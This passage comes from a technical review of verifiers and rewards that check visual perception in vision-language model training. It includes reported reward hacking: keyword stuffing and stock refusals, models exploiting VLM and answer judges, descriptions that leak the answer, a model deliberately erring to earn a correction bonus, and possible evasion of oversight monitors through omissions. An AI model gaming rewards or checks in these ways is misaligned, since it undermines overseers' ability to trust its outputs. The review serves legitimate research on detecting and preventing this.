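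On VisualProcessBench, the full system reached a macro-F1 of 67.5. Taking away parts of its input shows how much a verifier loses without the image:

| What the verifier receives besides the problem and solution | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Extracted facts only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

The text-only result may be too low, because the team trained the verifier with images. Scrambling the extracted facts lowered the full system's score to 59.8, below the result with no facts, so a bad second reading can lower the score more than leaving it out.

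The gain on this test probably came from giving the verifier the extracted facts as evidence, not from the gate. The paper counts a step as correct if its reward is above zero, and the gate multiplies the reward by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. When Wang and colleagues also gave the facts to outside judges, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose from 58.5 to 65.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored 67.1 without them, gained only 1.5 points.

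Comparisons with TIM-PRM and VisualPRM are less certain. The EVPV paper lists VisualPRM at 62.0 on this benchmark and the TIM-PRM paper lists it at 55.9, a difference larger than the gain from EVPV's extracted facts.

The gate can help when a system chooses among several solutions. With eight solutions per question from InternVL2.5-38B, choosing with EVPV raised overall accuracy from 45.4% to 55.2%, while VisualPRM reached 50.7%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, EVPV reached 41.7% and VisualPRM 41.4%. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem into the image, EVPV scored 29.5% with that smaller model and VisualPRM scored 35.8%, which is surprising because EVPV aims to check visual premises.

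EVPV also relies on the model to report its own premises. If the model marks a step as not depending on the image, the gate doesn't change that step's score, even if the step is false. The team used EVPV only to judge finished solutions. If it were used as a training reward, it could teach a model to omit doubtful premises. Perceval, covered in the next section, instead checks the visual statements in the response itself.

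### When a check for visual evidence backfires

A cheap way to check for visual evidence is to look for words that name things in the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on safety questions, where a model should answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. They used three rewards:

- The *outcome-only* reward depends on whether the model refused and on whether the question was harmless, ambiguous or risky.
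- The *answer-aware* reward adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- The *evidence-aware* reward adds a bonus for words from a list of things visible in the image, and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference.

A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses were *reward hacking*, meaning that they earned reward without doing the task. Examples include refusing a harmless question and giving a stock reply that ignores the image. The table gives the share of such responses on the clearly harmless or risky questions.

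| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With the keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The keyword check led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every model size. For the smallest model, the difference is only about seven responses on 320 test questions, but chance is a less likely explanation because the difference goes the same way at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing. A response earns half of the full bonus by mentioning a quarter of the listed items, whether or not it describes them correctly. On the bar chart, a response could earn credit for mentioning "March", "April" and "sales" while giving the wrong value for March.

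On questions about charts, the team replaced the keyword check with a VLM judge that saw the image and rated whether it supported the response's main claims. Hacking fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5%. Both the verifier and the task changed, although the paper presents this as a comparison in which only the verifier changes. The keyword version also has a separate penalty for unlisted words, which may have caused some of the harm. The chart judge was the same model that later measured hacking, so the trained model may have partly learned to satisfy that judge.

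These results do not show that VLM judges are safe in general. In the Perception-R1 experiments, a model apparently learned to exploit a 32-billion-parameter VLM judge within about 100 training steps. The hacking rates also mostly reflect refusals and stock replies on the safety questions, so they are only indirect evidence about misreadings.

### Overseeing a model by its reasoning alone

A person or an AI monitor who reads only the reasoning can check whether the answer follows from the description of the image, but usually not whether the description is true. Training on correct answers can make this oversight less useful, because it removes many of the errors such a reader would catch. In Xiao and colleagues' sample of geometry problems, every wrong answer that Qwen2-VL still gave after training contained a misreading, so a perfect check of the logic would have caught only those that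 also had a faulty step.

The overseer therefore needs the image, or a description from a source that has not seen the response. An overseer who reads the March bar before seeing the model's value for it cannot be swayed by that value, which is the idea behind TIM-PRM's open questions. If the model lists its visual premises, as in EVPV, the overseer should check the list against both the image and the calculation. A number that appears in the calculation but not in the question, the list or an earlier result may be a visual premise the model left off the list.

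## Checking each visual statement against the image

An overseer who compares a response with the image can identify the false sentence. Training could then penalize that sentence more than the rest of the response. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier called Perceval to automate this comparison. It receives an image, a question and a response, and returns the exact phrases in the response that misdescribe the image.

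### From a false sentence to a token penalty

Perceval is itself a VLM, and it writes out its check in three steps:

1. It lists the claims that the response makes about the image.
2. It compares each claim with the image and notes the evidence for or against it.
3. It copies out the false passages word for word, or states that the response is correct.

The supplement to *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) shows Perceval checking a response about a man on a bicycle. Perceval marks as correct the claim that he is sitting on it, but rejects the claim that there is a "promotional surfboard" behind him, identifying the object as a tyre. It also rejects the claim that he is riding, partly because the photograph shows no motion blur. This is debatable, since a fast exposure can capture a moving bicycle without blur.

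The team took most of its training images and questions from visual search datasets, in which a model must find a small object in a large picture. Qwen2.5-VL models answered each question three times, so the errors in the data are the models' own misreadings rather than planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked every response in the format above. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reproduce Gemini's checks, so Perceval also learned any mistakes in them.

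During reinforcement learning, software searches the response for each passage that Perceval has copied out and marks its tokens. If $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, the token's advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}'_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |\hat{A}_i|,$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the response and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1.

In the bar chart example, the response that misreads March as 45 and answers 11% has an advantage of −0.58. If Perceval marks the false reading, its tokens get −0.64 instead. The correct arithmetic that follows stays at −0.58, as does the correct reading in the response that later divides by the wrong month. Perceval increases the penalty on false statements but leaves the penalty on true statements in wrong-answer responses unchanged.

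The formula has less effect when the question is which month was higher. In the earlier group, where seven of eight responses answered April, the misreading had an advantage of 0.38. Perceval lowers this to 0.34, so training still makes the false sentence more probable. Even with $\alpha$ at its maximum of 1, the advantage would fall only to zero. If all eight responses answer April, both the advantage and the penalty are zero, however many misreadings Perceval finds. Perception-R1 avoids this problem by adding its score for visual facts to the reward.

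With a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.3$), the 3-billion-parameter model scored below plain GRPO on three of four benchmarks. Min and colleagues suggest that the penalty also applies to harmless words, because Perceval often marks a whole sentence for one false detail.

### What Perceval adds to answer-only training

The team trained two Qwen2.5-VL models using GRPO, with and without Perceval. It applied Perceval only to questions that test perception and used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on six of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight.

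| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large images) | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| MATH-Vision | 23.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| MathVista | 65.1% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| ChartQA | 83.3% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
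| Average of all eight | 58.2% | 59.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% |

Most scores rose, but some of the gains come from only a few questions. V* has 191 images, so the improvement there is six more right answers for the smaller model and four for the larger. On charts, the larger model got slightly worse. The smaller one improved, but a separate comparison in the paper lists it at 85.0% with the same penalty, which would nearly halve its gain.

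Performance on MATH-Vision improved even though Perceval never intervened on mathematics problems. Min and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reading of diagrams. This is plausible, but unlike Xiao and colleagues, they did not count misreadings before and after training.

The paper also doesn't report how accurate Perceval is, either as precision (the share of marked passages that are really false) or recall (the share of false passages that Perceval marks). Instead, Min and colleagues tracked the share of responses that Perceval flagged during training, which fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the model had been learning to get false statements past Perceval. But the share could also level off once the model had learned every evasion it could find, and the curve can't rule this out because it counts only what Perceval flags. Human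 labels on responses from early and late in training would be a better test.

Perceval can also help after training. The system cuts a response just before the first false passage, lets the model continue from there, and repeats this until Perceval finds no more false passages or the system reaches a limit. With a limit of 16 rounds, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on V* from 83.3% to 89.5%, while taking the most common of 16 independent answers gave 85.9%. On BLINK, the model scored 49.5% with Perceval and 48.4% with the most common answer. The comparison matches the number of attempts but not computation, because Perceval also writes a check in every round.

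### Rewriting the first false sentence

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, tried a similar repair without training either the model or the verifier. The verifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first sentence in the reasoning that misdescribes the image. The model is then told to stick to what the image shows and gets up to three attempts to rewrite that sentence before continuing from the new version. A second judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, measures the *unfaithful perception rate*, the share of sentences about the image that are false.

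The team tested four reasoning models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model and benchmark | False sentences, before | False sentences, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
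| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The fall in false sentences is partly a result of the design, because the method rewrites the sentences that Claude 3.7 rejects, and Claude 4 nearly always agrees with Claude 3.7. With Claude 4's labels treated as correct, Claude 3.7 scored an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 97.8 on false sentences. Agreement with people was weaker. Across 300 responses, the number of false sentences Claude 4 found correlated at 0.69 with the numbers two human annotators found. This correlation compares only the totals for each response, so a judge could reject the wrong sentence and still match the human count.

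Accuracy is more independent evidence, and it rose in five of the six tests. But OpenVLThinker lost 3 points even though its false sentences fell by four fifths. ThinkLite-VL's rate of false sentences on MMVP still dropped to 2.1% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude 3.7 as the detector, but the model's accuracy fell to 32.0%, from 35.0% without intervention. The interruptions may have disturbed the reasoning, or the model may have lost some right answers that had depended on a lucky misreading.

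Of 5,532 sentences that the detector rejected, the model fixed 2,096 at the first attempt and 1,219 at the second or third. The other 2,217 (40%) were still false after three attempts. In those cases, the procedure keeps the last version and the reasoning continues from it. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to correct these sentences, which would fit the finding that models tend to repeat their misreadings.

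### Credit from the model's own probabilities

Some researchers try to avoid a separate verifier by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. They start from the observation in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* that only a small fraction of a response's tokens depend strongly on the image.

Wu and colleagues found that simply giving these visual tokens more weight is harmful. On graph colouring, the share of graphs that the model transcribed correctly fell from 22.6% with ordinary GRPO to 15.4%, 14.2% and 2.2% as the weight increased. A better method would need to distinguish good visual tokens from bad ones.

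TPAE, the method in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, measures two things for each token. *Visual dependency* is how much the model's prediction of the token changes when a mask like PAPO's hides most of the image. *Entropy* is how uncertain the prediction is. In 12,800 responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model became more certain as visual dependency rose when its final answer was right, but stayed uncertain even where it relied heavily on the image when its answer was wrong.

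TPAE therefore compares each token with the same token in correct responses to the same question. It calculates a distance $M$, roughly the number of standard deviations between this token's two measurements and their usual values, and penalizes the token if the distance exceeds 3.03:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{TPAE}} = \hat{A} + \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\min(0,\, 3.03 - M)\big) - 0.5.$$

The penalty grows from 0 towards 0.5 as $M$ increases. Unlike Perceval's penalty, it does not shrink with the advantage, so it can turn the 0.38 in the April example into −0.12.

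Three annotators examined 200 of the unusual tokens in wrong responses. They classified 68.5% as perception errors, 18.8% as reasoning errors and 3.7% as harmless. The statistic therefore picks out real errors, but a sample of flagged tokens can't be used to estimate how many misreadings it misses. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 47.6% with TPAE, compared with 43.9% with GRPO, and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 60.6%, compared with 58.3%.

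The weak point is the comparison group, because a response counts as correct if its answer is correct, even if it misreads the image. In the April example, most of the correct responses misread March as 45, so the misreading helps define what is normal. A confident misreading can also have the same two measurements as a confident correct reading. A token that appears in no correct response gets no penalty, so if every correct response calls a cap black, the word "blue" in a wrong response keeps its ordinary advantage.

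PDCR, a method from Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, uses the known answer in a different way. After each reasoning step, it measures how probable the model now finds the right answer $Y$:

$$g_k = \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid I, q, h_{1:k}) - \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid I, q, h_{1:k-1}).$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $h_{1:k}$ the reasoning up to step $k$. A step earns credit for raising this probability, plus a share of the gains from later steps. An earlier method for text, PACR, compared all steps with one another. Visual steps make up only about 31% of the total and their gains follow a different distribution, so PDCR compares them only with other visual steps. It identifies visual steps by measuring how much less probable each step becomes when a blank white image replaces the real one. This classification matched GPT-5's labels for 76.2% of steps.

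The gains were modest. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.5% with GRPO, 52.2% with PACR and 52.9% with PDCR. When the researchers split the steps into two groups at random, instead of separating visual steps from the others, the average was 52.3%, so the correct split added 0.6 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it added 1.1 points.

On the percentage question, writing that March stands at 40 should raise the probability of the correct answer, 25%. Unlike answer-only training, PDCR could therefore reward that step even if the response later divides by the wrong month, or if all eight responses fail. On the question of which month was higher, PDCR has the same weakness as VisualPRM's labels. April is higher whether a response reads March as 40 or 45, so both readings should earn about the same reward.

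Without a verifier, training can measure where a model relied on the image, how confident it was and whether a step helped, but these measurements don't establish that its statements match the image. Uppaal and colleagues also tried to detect false sentences from ThinkLite-VL's internal activations and by simple prompting. The best detector scored an F1 of 30.8 on false sentences.

### Omissions, padding and shared blind spots

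Checking claims one by one cannot easily catch a missing claim. Perceval is instructed to look for important details that the response leaves out, but its verdict can contain only phrases copied from the response. If a response never gives the value for March, Perceval has no phrase to mark. A model in training could therefore avoid penalties by describing less of the image. Min and colleagues did not test for this, so the risk is inferred from the verdict format. Perception-R1 does penalize omissions, because it checks responses against a list of reference facts.

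Adding true but irrelevant statements to a response earns nothing extra from Perceval, which only subtracts, but it would increase a reward based on the share of false sentences. If one of a response's two sentences about the image is false, the rate is 50%. Adding eight true sentences about the title and the colour of the bars would lower it to 10%. Uppaal and colleagues used this rate only for evaluation, so training did not reward padding. The closest evidence from training is the keyword stuffing that Yao and colleagues observed when they rewarded models for naming things in the image.

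The verifier may also misread the same details as the model it checks. Perceval and the models it checks started from the same Qwen2.5-VL models. Gemini's labels may have taught Perceval to use the image better, but neither model could easily recover details that both vision encoders blur. No experiment has isolated this effect. In the closest test, ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences on MMVP, and the rate of false sentences fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, compared with 1.7% when Claude 3.7 checked them. But Claude is a much stronger model, so the difference may not come from ThinkLite-VL misreading the same details twice. A verifier of the same size from another family would make a fairer comparison.

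Checking takes extra computation. Measuring confidence after every step raised the computation needed for training to about 1.5 times that of GRPO, and PDCR needs one further pass per response for the blank image. Yoon and colleagues note that the trained model writes shorter responses, which saves some computation later. TPAE also needs a second pass, with the masked image. Perceval probably needs more computation because it writes an analysis of every response to a perception question, but Min and colleagues give no figure. EVPV saves computation by reading the image only once per problem, but its extractor then has to predict which facts the solutions will use.

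## Answering from the description alone as a test of the description

An omission that Perceval cannot mark becomes obvious when another reader has to answer the question from the description alone. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a training reward. A text-only language model tries to answer from the VLM's description of the image, and the VLM is rewarded for the description if the answer is right.

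### The blindfolded reasoner

The prompt tells the VLM to alternate between two kinds of marked block. It plans and draws inferences in thinking blocks, and lists or quotes what it sees in recognition blocks. Software then passes the question and all the recognition blocks, $a_p$, to Qwen2.5-14B, which never receives the image. The perception reward is

$$R_P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the text-only model answers correctly from } a_p, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

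A penalty for recognition blocks above a set length, such as 800 tokens, discourages the VLM from transcribing the whole picture. The total reward is $R = R_O + 0.3\,R_P$, where $R_O$ scores the final answer, and a response's advantage $A$ is its total reward minus the group's average. If the final answer is wrong, the method also adjusts the advantage of the tokens in the recognition blocks:

$$A' = \begin{cases} A + 0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 1, \\ A - 0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 0. \end{cases}$$

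Wang and colleagues argue that a wrong answer after a sufficient description suggests faulty reasoning, so training should penalize the description less. They call the whole scheme modality-aware credit assignment (MoCA).

The table applies it to the eight responses to the percentage question, assuming the text-only model gets the arithmetic right. The answer-only figures differ from the earlier ones because MoCA does not divide by the standard deviation.

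| Response | Number | Answer reward only | MoCA, reasoning | MoCA, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 40 and 50, answers 25% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misreads March as 45, answers 11% | 5 | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Reads 40 and 50, answers 20% | 1 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The correct reading in the last row is now barely penalized. Nearly all of that change comes from the added 0.3, which also reduces the penalty on the faulty division. If all eight responses had answered wrongly and only this one had read the chart correctly, its division by the wrong month would have an advantage of 0.26, so training would reinforce that mistake.

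### Sufficient is not the same as true

The test checks whether a description is enough to answer one particular question. If the question is which month was higher, the false description "March 45, April 50" passes because the text-only model correctly answers April. That description gets the same reward as the true one, so MoCA does no more to correct it than an answer-level reward would.

A description can also fail by leaving out a fact the question needs, even if everything in it is true. On the percentage question, "April stands at 50 and March is lower" is correct, but nobody can calculate the rise from it. This description would pass a claim-by-claim check but score zero with the blindfolded reasoner. For this reason, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write captions, scores unsupported claims and missing facts separately. In its experiments, training with a single overall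 score sharply reduced false claims, but the captions left out more facts.

Some descriptions pass without contributing anything, because the text-only model also sees the question, and the experiments without images showed that the question alone can be enough to answer it. A simple correction would be to subtract the text-only model's score without a description, but the reward does not do this.

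### What the perception reward added

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 questions, ranging from science problems to financial tables and detailed photographs. They tested it on nine benchmarks in three groups. The table gives the average for each group.

| Version | Fine visual detail | Documents and slides | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
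| Prompt for marked blocks, no training | 71.0% | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| Answer reward only | 77.4% | 42.3% | 53.5% |
| Answer and perception rewards, simply added | 80.0% | 43.7% | 53.1% |
| Full MoCA | 82.6% | 45.5% | 53.3% |

Compared with the answer reward alone, MoCA added 5.2 points on fine detail and 3.2 on documents, but nothing on reasoning. The largest gain was on the small-object test V*, where accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.6%, or about 13 more images answered correctly. About half of the improvement on fine detail came from the adjustment for wrong answers, a surprisingly large share for a rule that changes an advantage by only a fifth.

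The choice of answer judge also affected the results. In all the trained versions above, the judge follows a written procedure: identify the type of answer, extract it, then compare. With an ordinary judge prompt and no perception reward, the model learned to exploit the looser judge, and its average over all nine benchmarks was 55.9%, compared with 57.7% for the answer reward with the procedure.

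The gains appear where better reading should help, but the team did not count misreadings before and after training.

### When the blindfolded reasoner makes the mistake

A text-only model can also fail on a description that was good enough to answer from, and the VLM then loses reward for the text-only model's error. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues sampled 979 descriptions from the VLM's responses. Three annotators saw each description with the question and the correct answer, and judged whether the answer followed from the description.

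| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model answered correctly | 550 | 44 |
| Text-only model failed | 90 | 295 |

The text-only test and the annotators agreed in 86.3% of cases. But of the 385 descriptions that the text-only model failed on, the annotators judged 90 sufficient. By that standard, 23% of the failures that the method attributes to perception were reasoning errors by the text-only model. Knowing the correct answer may have made the annotators lenient, in which case the true share is lower. The share could be higher among responses with wrong answers, where the extra penalty applies, because a problem whose reasoning is too hard for the VLM may also be too hard for a 14-billion-parameter text model.

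Wang and colleagues argue that MoCA is robust to these errors because it protects good descriptions. But they define this protection to apply only when the text-only model succeeds. If that model fails on a sufficient description and the VLM's answer is also wrong, the description gets the extra penalty.

The annotators did not see the images, so they judged whether a description gave enough information to answer the question, not whether it was true. A description that gave March as 45 would count as sufficient for the question of which month was higher even if that value were wrong, and both verdicts would agree.

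### Descriptions that contain the answer

The easiest way to pass the test is to put the answer in the description, as one of MoCA's published examples does. The question is which of four company logos does not appear in a set of slides. The recognition blocks first list Facebook, Cargo and Manta as present, which is useful evidence, but then add that "AWS is the correct answer to the user's request," so the text-only model only has to copy the answer.

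When a description contains the answer, the perception reward becomes a second reward for the answer. A model that misreads the image but reaches the right answer by luck can earn both rewards by writing that answer in its recognition blocks. MoCA's prompt reserves these blocks for evidence, but its reward has no term that enforces this.

PRCo, the method in Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, does penalize leakage. One model plays two roles. As the *observer*, it sees the image and the question and writes four alternative captions. As the *solver*, it answers the question eight times from each caption. The reward for a caption $c$ is

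$$r^O = (1 - \text{leak}) \times \text{share of the solver's answers that are correct},$$

where leak is 1 if a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, finds that the caption gives away the answer to the question. On the percentage question, a caption with 40 and 50 might lead to six correct answers out of eight and earn 0.75. A caption with 45 and 50 would probably earn 0. So would "sales rose by 25%", even if all eight answers were correct. When the question is which month was higher, the caption with 45 still earns full reward.

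Evidence and answer are harder to separate when the question asks for something directly visible, such as the value for March, because any sufficient caption must contain the answer.

### How the observer and solver train together

The solver receives its own reward for correct answers. Training compares captions only with other captions, and answers only with other answers from the same caption. The solver works without the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps and with it after that. Miao and colleagues found that a solver with early access to the image tends not to use the captions, which leaves little signal for improving them.

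With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PRCo averaged 49.6% over eight benchmarks. GRPO reached 45.5%, and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO from which PRCo takes several settings, reached 47.4%. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead over DAPO was 1.3 points. Removing parts of the method from the 7-billion-parameter version gave these averages:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full PRCo | 49.6% |
| No leakage check | 48.7% |
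| Captions scored by a fixed copy of the original model | 48.2% |
| Solver never gets the image back | 47.7% |
| Solver has the image from the start | 47.2% |

The evidence for the leakage check comes largely from one benchmark. Without the check, accuracy on We-Math fell from 50.3% to 44.2%, which accounts for about four fifths of the drop in the average. Accuracy on MathVerse and LogicVista rose slightly.

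There is some direct evidence that PRCo improves reading. When GPT-5.1 sorted the wrong answers on We-Math by type, PRCo had 39.2% fewer perception errors than the untrained model, and GRPO had 7.6% fewer. Both counts cover only wrong answers, so the same bias affects both methods.

The team also checked the caption reward against GPT-5.5, which could see the images. For each of 200 training questions, GPT-5.5 rated four captions on a scale from erroneous or irrelevant to accurate and comprehensive. When it rated one caption above another, the reward ranked the two in the same order 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not directly verify each visual statement.

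Giving the image back to the solver weakens the test, because the solver can now succeed despite a poor caption. It also may not protect against a false caption. The solver is instructed to work from the caption and check the image only when the caption lacks information. If the caption wrongly puts March at 45, the solver already has a value for March and no reason to check the image.

### Vision-SR1: the model tests its own description

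*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no second model. The VLM earns a visual reward if it gives the right answer in a second pass, working from its own description alone. This is the self-reward from the puzzle experiments, where a single attempt was little better than the final answer as a measure of correct transcription. However, it adds little training time. In one comparison, training took 13 hours instead of 10.5.

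The table compares Vision-SR1 with training on answers alone, using the same 47,000 questions and averaging over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Better descriptions probably do not explain these gains. Li and colleagues measured a "language shortcut rate", the share of responses that were correct even though Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach the answer from the description. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the unweighted average over the seven benchmarks was 8.7% both with and without the self-reward. The paper's averages, which apparently weight the benchmarks differently, are 9.8% and 10.1%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the unweighted averages were 8.4% and 9.1%.

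Some of these "shortcuts" may also be misnamed, because they may be correct readings that the model never wrote down. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, points out that a model may leave a detail out of its description and still use it when answering.

Part of the gain may come from the practice the second pass gives the model in reasoning over text. Vision-SR1 scored 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, compared with 85.5% after training on answers alone. It is also unclear from the paper's formulas how the visual reward improves the description, because they apply the reward to the tokens of the second pass, where the description is part of the input. The reward also does not penalize descriptions that contain the answer.

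### What is hard to put into words

All three methods assume that text can convey the information needed to answer the question. Wang and colleagues raise the objection that it may not, using mazes as an example. They reply that a model reasoning in explicit steps has to extract separate facts from the image anyway, such as "the slope is positive", and that the test requires only those facts, not a full description of the image.

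Mazes are easy to express as text because a grid of symbols captures the whole layout. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of 100 mazes from images and 90 from a correct text grid. The older Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 from images and 80 from text. The hard part is producing the grid from the picture. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), which also compares mazes as images and as text, found that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking already lost accuracy when it had to locate positions in the image.

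A model can lose detail after it has encoded the image. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) asked models to transcribe grids cell by cell. On a 12-by-12 grid, Qwen3-VL got 35% of the cells right, while guessing would have given 33%. Yet a small network trained on the output of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder recovered every cell of a 32-by-32 grid. A description can therefore fail the sufficiency test even though the encoder captured the detail needed.

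On ordinary benchmarks, replacing an image with a description seems to lose little. Yang and colleagues had four VLMs describe images before seeing the questions, then answer from those descriptions alone. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, each model scored 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when it answered from the image.

*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) suggests better candidates for what text cannot convey. It hypothesizes that these include tasks that require mentally rotating or folding an object, and comparisons of slightly different curves or alignments. Miao and colleagues add texture and fine geometric detail. If no description can convey the necessary detail, every description fails the test and the perception reward cannot favour one over another. MoCA would still increase the penalty on the description in every wrong response, however accurate the description was.

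## Training a model to recover from a planted misreading

The description rewards in the last section are meant to make a model describe the image better. In *MIRA*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume that some misreadings will happen anyway and train the model to notice and repair them. They plant a false description at the start of the model's reasoning, as Lyu and colleagues did in their recovery fine-tuning. But they use reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write example corrections for the model to copy.

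### Making a falsehood that changes the answer

Before training, the team builds each false description in three steps:

1. The model that is about to be trained, in the main experiment Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes whatever in the image bears on the question.
2. GPT-5.4 receives the image, the question, the correct answer and this description, and falsifies a set number of details. Its instructions forbid changing anything the question already states. They ask for mistakes a viewer could plausibly make, such as misreading a chart by one or two scale units or swapping two nearby points in a diagram. GPT-5.4 also lists every change it makes.
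3. A text-only model answers the question from each description. The team keeps the example only if the answer is right with the original description and wrong with the false one.

In the bar chart example, changing March from 40 to 45 passes this check on the percentage question, because the answer changes from 25% to 11%. The same change fails on the question of which month was higher, because the answer is April either way. MIRA therefore never trains on planted misreadings that don't change the answer.

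The check also tends to remove questions where the model misreads a detail that decides the answer, because the text-only model must first answer correctly from the model's own description. So most planted errors concern images that the model can read correctly, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

The team started with about 18,000 questions and added roughly half as many copies with false descriptions.

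### The model's own words, with a cue in half the responses

The false description goes at the start of the model's response, as if the model had written it. Training does not update the model on these words, so the model does not learn to produce them.

Models often treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used text-only problems and placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own response. Results were less uniform for the vision-language models that Lyu and colleagues tested.

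Yin and colleagues' test of placement is inconclusive. Planting the description in the model's response gave an average of 53.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for planting it in the user's message. But only the response version included cues to look again. Without cues, the scores on the four mathematics benchmarks were 55.1% for the response version and 55.5% for the user's message version. The user's message also warned that the description might contain errors.

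The model writes eight responses to each question. In four of them, chosen at random, the software adds a cue such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image" after the false description. The other four continue directly from the false description. GRPO learns only from differences among responses to the same question, and mixing cued and uncued responses makes it more likely that some recover and others do not. If an uncued response recovers, training reinforces unprompted correction, which the model will need later when there are no cues. If only cued responses recover, training discourages building on the false description, but there is no unprompted correction to reinforce.

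### Why a correction counts only with the right answer

The reward is

$$R = 0.4\, r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{cor}}\, r_{\text{format}}\, r_{\text{acc}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response uses the required format, and $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if its answer is right. The correction reward, $r_{\text{cor}}$, is the share of planted errors that, according to a judge model, the response explicitly rejects and replaces with the original detail. It is zero for questions without a planted error.

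| Response after the planted "March stands at 45" | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects 45, reads 40, answers 25% | 1.6 |
| Uses 40 without comment, answers 25% | 1.4 |
| Keeps 45, answers 11% | 0.4 |
| Rejects 45, reads 40, divides by the wrong month, answers 20% | 0.4 |

Multiplying the three terms prevents a model from exploiting the judge by pairing a convincing correction with a wrong answer. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a successful second look gets no reward. PEARL's gate works in the opposite direction, holding back training on the full problem until the model has answered something about the image correctly.

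The bonus also covers only the errors on GPT-5.4's list, so the model cannot earn it by making mistakes of its own. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to make mistakes to earn a reward for correcting them. They tried a reward that gave 1 for a wrong first answer followed by a right one, and 0.75 for two right answers. After about 200 training steps, the model was reasoning correctly, deliberately giving a wrong first answer, and then correcting it.

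### What the planted errors added

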